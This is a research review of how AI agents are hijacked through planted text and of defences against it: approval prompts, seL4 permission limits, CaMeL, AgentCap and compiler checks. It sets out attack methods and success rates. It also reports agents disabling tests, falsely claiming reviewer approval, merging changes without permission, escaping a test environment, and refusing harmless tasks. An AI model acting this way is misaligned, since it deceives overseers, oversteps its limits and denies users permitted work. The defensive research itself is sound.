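Turning off approval requests removes less protection if people weren't reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many requests stop paying attention. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, users approve 93 per cent of requests.

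A 93 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that users are approving requests carelessly. Almost everything an agent asks to do is harmless, so a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly every request. If one request in a thousand came from an attacker and the user refused only that one, the approval rate would be 99.9 per cent. The 7 per cent that users refuse must mostly be requests they disliked for other reasons. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many users approve them.

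The tests of Operator with an attentive and an inattentive user showed that careful reading can make a large difference. The table gives the calculated share of harmful actions that would go ahead when this effect is combined with the rise in auto-approval. The calculation assumes that hijackings are equally common in sessions with and without approval requests, and that nobody interrupts in time.

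| Harmful requests that users refuse when asked | Go ahead with 20% auto-approval | Go ahead with 40% auto-approval | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 40% | 2 times |
| 90% | 28% | 46% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 1.2 times |
| None | 100% | 100% | None |

Doubling the use of auto-approval at most doubles the harm, and only if people had been reviewing every request perfectly. If they had been clicking "approve" without looking, turning the requests off doesn't increase the harm, and users can no longer mistake the requests for protection.

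The assumption that hijackings are equally common in both kinds of session may be wrong in either direction. Careful users might turn on auto-approval only for work in a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can do little damage. Or users might turn it on for long tasks, where the agent reads more outside material and encounters more attacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new ability must be configured separately. It also offered a setting that disabled all approval requests, which it calls unsafe in most situations.

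Auto mode, whose probes and classifier did very well in Anthropic's browser tests, is meant to be a safer alternative. It moves much of the checking from a person to software, which doesn't get tired but can be fooled by attacks it hasn't been trained to recognise. Switching from approving each action to auto mode therefore doesn't simply mean less checking. It makes people safer if the software catches more harmful actions than they would have caught themselves.

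The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. Asking helps when the agent is unsure what its user wants, but a well-disguised attack works because it gives the agent no reason to be unsure. Sehwag and colleagues found that attackers can also exploit the agent's questions.

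### Checking the work afterwards

People who no longer approve each step may rely on the agent's summary of what it did. That method can fail even when nobody is attacking, as Zhang's sessions show. Besides the cases of misreported success, about 2 per cent of sessions included serious attempts to avoid oversight. Some agents merged changes into a project's main version without permission. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or disabled a test after concluding in their reasoning that they should not. At five sessions a day, a user would have one such session about every ten days.

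An attacker can also tell a hijacked agent to leave things out of its summary. Most of the thousands of successful attacks in the 2026 competition required this kind of concealment. A record of actions that the scaffold keeps independently of the model is better evidence than the model's summary, if somebody reads it.

Most of the figures on supervision come from Anthropic and describe its own customers. Nearly half of the actions those customers' agents took were in software engineering. Programmers can test an agent's work and undo many of its mistakes, so people who use agents for banking or medical records may behave differently. The company has begun to let outsiders look at its data. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

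## Tests that assume the hijacked agent makes no mistakes

Reviewing an agent's actions only helps if the reviewer is attentive. Developers can also remove the access an agent would need to do harm. An email assistant that can't open the calendar can't send its contents to a stranger, no matter how capable the assistant is or how completely the stranger's message has hijacked it.

This kind of protection doesn't depend on the agent making mistakes, so better execution can't weaken it. To measure it, researchers can set all three factors in the formula attack success = exposure × acceptance × completion to 100 per cent. This assumes that the agent reads the planted text, accepts it and carries it out perfectly. If an otherwise achievable attack still fails, the limits stopped it. The share of attacks that succeed is the maximum for a real agent, which may get closer to it by improving but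 cannot exceed it unless the limits fail.

### Refusing functions the task does not need

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) measured both an ordinary and a worst-case attack success rate. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access. Its code is short enough, at about 10,000 lines, that its developers could prove mathematically that certain versions enforce their rules. A program on seL4 can act only through permissions it holds, and it cannot forge them. Security engineers call these permissions "capabilities", a term unrelated to an agent's skill.

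Alhindi ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini inside seL4 and gave it AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. In one configuration, the agent had permission to call every function. In the other, it had permission to call only the functions the user's task needed, though the model still saw the full list and could try to call the rest. Alhindi ran each of 249 attacks three times against each configuration.

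Without limits, 358 of the 747 attack runs succeeded. With limits, the kernel stopped 233 of those 358 (65 per cent) by refusing a function that the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model did not follow the planted text that time, and 35 still succeeded. A further 17 attacks failed without limits but succeeded with them, bringing the total that succeeded with limits to 52. All 52 used only functions that the user's task required. About half sent money to the attacker, using the function that the agent needed to pay the user's bill.

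In the worst-case test, a script replaced the model. The script did the user's task and, once the planted text appeared, made every call that the attacker's goal required. Without limits, it succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases, so nearly all the attacks were achievable and the script made almost no mistakes. With limits, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73 per cent), and 67 got through.

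| Functions the agent may use | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, faultless script |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 99.6% |
| Only those the task needs | 7% | 27% |

The 7 per cent rate is therefore partly due to the model's own resistance and mistakes. The limits allowed 67 attacks, each run three times, but GPT-4o-mini completed only 52 of those 201 attempts. A more obedient or more skilful model could raise the rate to 27 per cent with the limits in place, and from 48 per cent to almost 100 without them.

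The 27 per cent ceiling holds only for these attacks and permissions. The script was limited to AgentDojo's fixed goals, whereas a real attacker who knew that an agent could send money would probably try to steal some. Alhindi also took the permissions from AgentDojo's reference solution to each task. Someone who had to set permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

The agent completed 58 per cent of ordinary tasks with limits and 68 per cent without. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function it didn't need and the kernel blocked the call. With only 37 tasks, the ten-point difference could be due to chance, but the true difference could also be larger.

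A skilled agent might still defeat the limits by finding a flaw in the software that enforces them. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026, they used a flaw in the program that supplied software packages, their only permitted connection to the outside. seL4's proofs make such a flaw less likely, but they don't cover Alhindi's prototype, which was a debugging version that ran on an emulated computer.

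### CaMeL: planning before reading

Permission to send money doesn't determine who receives it. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, also tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, finds Bob's address and sends the message.
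2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees what the tools return.
3. To find Bob's address, the interpreter passes the chat messages to a second model, which has no tools. It stores this model's answer as a value in the program.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and with who may read it. Bob's address keeps a tag showing that it came from the chat.
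5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy to the inputs and their tags, and either allows the call or refuses it.

If a stranger posts a request for the user's calendar in the channel, nothing happens, because the program has no step that opens the calendar. But if the stranger posts a false address for Bob, the program would run as planned and send the message to the wrong person, unless a policy blocked messages to addresses from that source. CaMeL therefore needs the tags as well as the fixed plan.

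The drawback is that the planning model must anticipate everything the agent may need to do. If an ordinary agent opens a file and finds a reference to a second file, it can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for this.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent without a defence. CaMeL also used more than three times as much text per task, partly because the models had to keep repairing faulty programs. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning, which put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

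Some of the apparent security in these tests again came from incompetence. IBM's Granite-4.2-8B never produced a working program in 68 per cent of runs. No attack on that model succeeded, but it completed only 7 per cent of its users' tasks while under attack.

Agents that operate a computer through the screen are a harder case, because the planning model cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs with branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, the leading companies' models kept at most 57 per cent of their normal performance.

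### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but in many products one agent now hands parts of a job to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that protecting each agent separately does not fully protect the team. They asked three CaMeL agents working together to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants in a database. Planted text in the database could not change the plan of the agent that read it. But the coordinating agent copied the text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

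The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. The receiving agent can use the data in its program, but its planning model never reads the data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the extension. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents relied on one agent passing planted text to another as an instruction. The researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, so the results measure the effect of the separation alone.

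The separation depends on accurate tags, and CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences. If planted text determines which of two values the program uses, the result may still be tagged as trusted.

Alhindi found a similar problem in a team of five agents that paid invoices. No single agent could do all three of reading strangers' messages, seeing private data and taking actions, but the agents passed information to each other. In 7 of 40 runs, a planted note in an email led the coordinating agent to change a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent. This works only when the team needs a few predictable facts from each message.

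### Permission for a single call

AgentCap lets the model plan as it goes but requires a new permission for every tool call (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*). A policy engine issues these permissions, which are signed, short-lived and limited to a particular action, purpose and number of uses. The engine also checks where sensitive details came from, and refuses a payment if the payee's name appears only in an untrusted document. This check would stop many of the thefts that seL4 allowed.

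On the full set of AgentDojo tests, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. The rate for GPT-5.4 without AgentCap is surprisingly high, given that Sehwag and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on the model through retrieved material. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao turned off the model's reasoning for the AgentCap tests, which may explain some of the difference.

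No attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4, but the same kind of policy let some through with GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 may not have attempted those attacks, so its result is not a worst case. Running a script like Alhindi's would show how many attacks a hijacked agent could complete if it made no mistakes.

Another design enforces permissions through a programming language. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its actions as code. Before the code runs, a compiler checks it and rejects any program that uses a permission it doesn't have or could leak a protected secret. The design assumes the model may be malicious, so safety doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

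With the compiler's protection, two models leaked no secrets in 131 trials each. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets twice and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them 11 times, mostly because the user asked for them. Planted instructions caused only three of the leaks, so the trials are weak evidence of how many such attacks the compiler would stop. The compiler's design is better evidence, as is a separate run on AgentDojo in which only one attack met the test's definition of success. In customer-service tasks, agents that wrote code under the compiler's rules did slightly better than agents with ordinary tools, so this kind of restriction need not make agents worse at their tasks.

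### Do better models pay less for protection?

If CaMeL lowers task success because models plan badly, it should do so less for models that plan better. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured ordinary task success with and without their extension on industrial maintenance tasks and the AgentDojo tasks.

| Model | Maintenance, no CaMeL | Maintenance, multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, no CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, multi-CaMeL |
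|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64% | 27% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 51% | 76% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 48% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 80% | 87% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 68% | 69% | 53% |

With multi-CaMeL, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 kept 59 per cent of its normal success rate on the maintenance tasks and 32 per cent on the AgentDojo tasks. The newer GPT-5.5 kept 91 and 76 per cent.

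Losses in percentage points can be misleading here. On the AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both lost 20.6 points, but GPT-5.5 kept about three-quarters of its earlier performance, while Flash-Lite kept only a quarter.

The improvement isn't steady. Fable 5 lost more than GPT-5.5 did on the maintenance tasks. It also often refused harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it recognised a test built around attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell only from 91 to 84 per cent.

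Xu and colleagues found no significant relation between capability and the rate of faulty CaMeL programs among their 15 models. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63 to 56 per cent for Gemma-4-12B and from 84 to 37 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. Success with CaMeL seems to depend on the ability to write a complete program in advance, which some otherwise capable models lack.

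With AgentCap, unlike CaMeL, the newer model lost more tasks. GPT-4o completed 3 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks than it did without the defense, and GPT-5.4 completed 7 fewer. A difference of four tasks in single runs could be chance, and on another test the newer model lost less. Still, better models may not reduce AgentCap's losses as they did CaMeL's, because when a policy wrongly refuses a legitimate call, a better plan helps only if there is another permitted way to do the task.

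So the progress that removes accidental protection can also reduce how many task successes an agent loses when it uses CaMeL's deliberate protection. Developers may still hesitate to adopt CaMeL, because no attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. On those tests, adding CaMeL would lose about a quarter of the agent's successes on AgentDojo tasks without preventing any hijackings. The benefit would come from stopping attacks that the tests didn't include. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, attackers hijacked GPT-5.5 within 15 tries about a fifth of the time.

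### What still gets through

Attackers can do harm with actions that the user's task allows. Foerster and colleagues call one version "branch steering". An agent's plan may include a step for closing cookie notices, and an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent then follows its plan and clicks through to a malicious site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

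An attacker may also just want the agent to give a false answer. For example, a planted message could make an email assistant say in a summary that a meeting has moved, and the user might miss the meeting. Limits on tools cannot prevent this, since the agent has only written text. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that AgentCap missed some attacks of this type. Xu and colleagues excluded AgentDojo's one goal of this type from their attack success rates. Odersky and colleagues promise only safe operations, not correct answers.

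Policies can contain mistakes too. Some attacks got past AgentCap because its policy didn't protect a particular detail or didn't mark a source as untrusted. Policies can also be too strict. In a customer-service example, AgentCap's checking tool found that two rules conflicted, so no agent could delete a customer's record. Nikolaou and colleagues check a whole CaMeL program against its policies before it runs. This can catch a missing approval step early, but only if someone has written a rule that requires one.

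Having the agent's own model write the policy saves work but brings back the original problem. When Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that works this way, attacks succeeded against 14 of the 15 models. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0 per cent for the smallest model to 14.2 per cent for the largest. The larger models were easier to hijack, and the policies they wrote didn't compensate for this. Depending on the model, the policies also blocked between 25 and 77 per cent of the changes that agents tried to make under attack, including some that users wanted.

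CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, uses fixed rules to generate its policy from the tools' descriptions. It sends a message or payment only to a recipient the user has named, and no attack succeeded in 13,935 tests. But agents using it completed only 28.1 per cent of ordinary tasks. If the user describes a recipient without giving the name or address, CapLite has to ask for confirmation, and the protection fails if the user confirms an attacker's address.

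Odersky and colleagues warn that people tend to ignore such requests. Users may also switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, as experienced Claude Code users do with approval requests. These experiments used automated tests, so they don't measure how often that would happen. Alhindi's system sets an agent's permissions before it starts and doesn't let anyone change them while it runs, but a frustrated user can still go back to an unrestricted agent.
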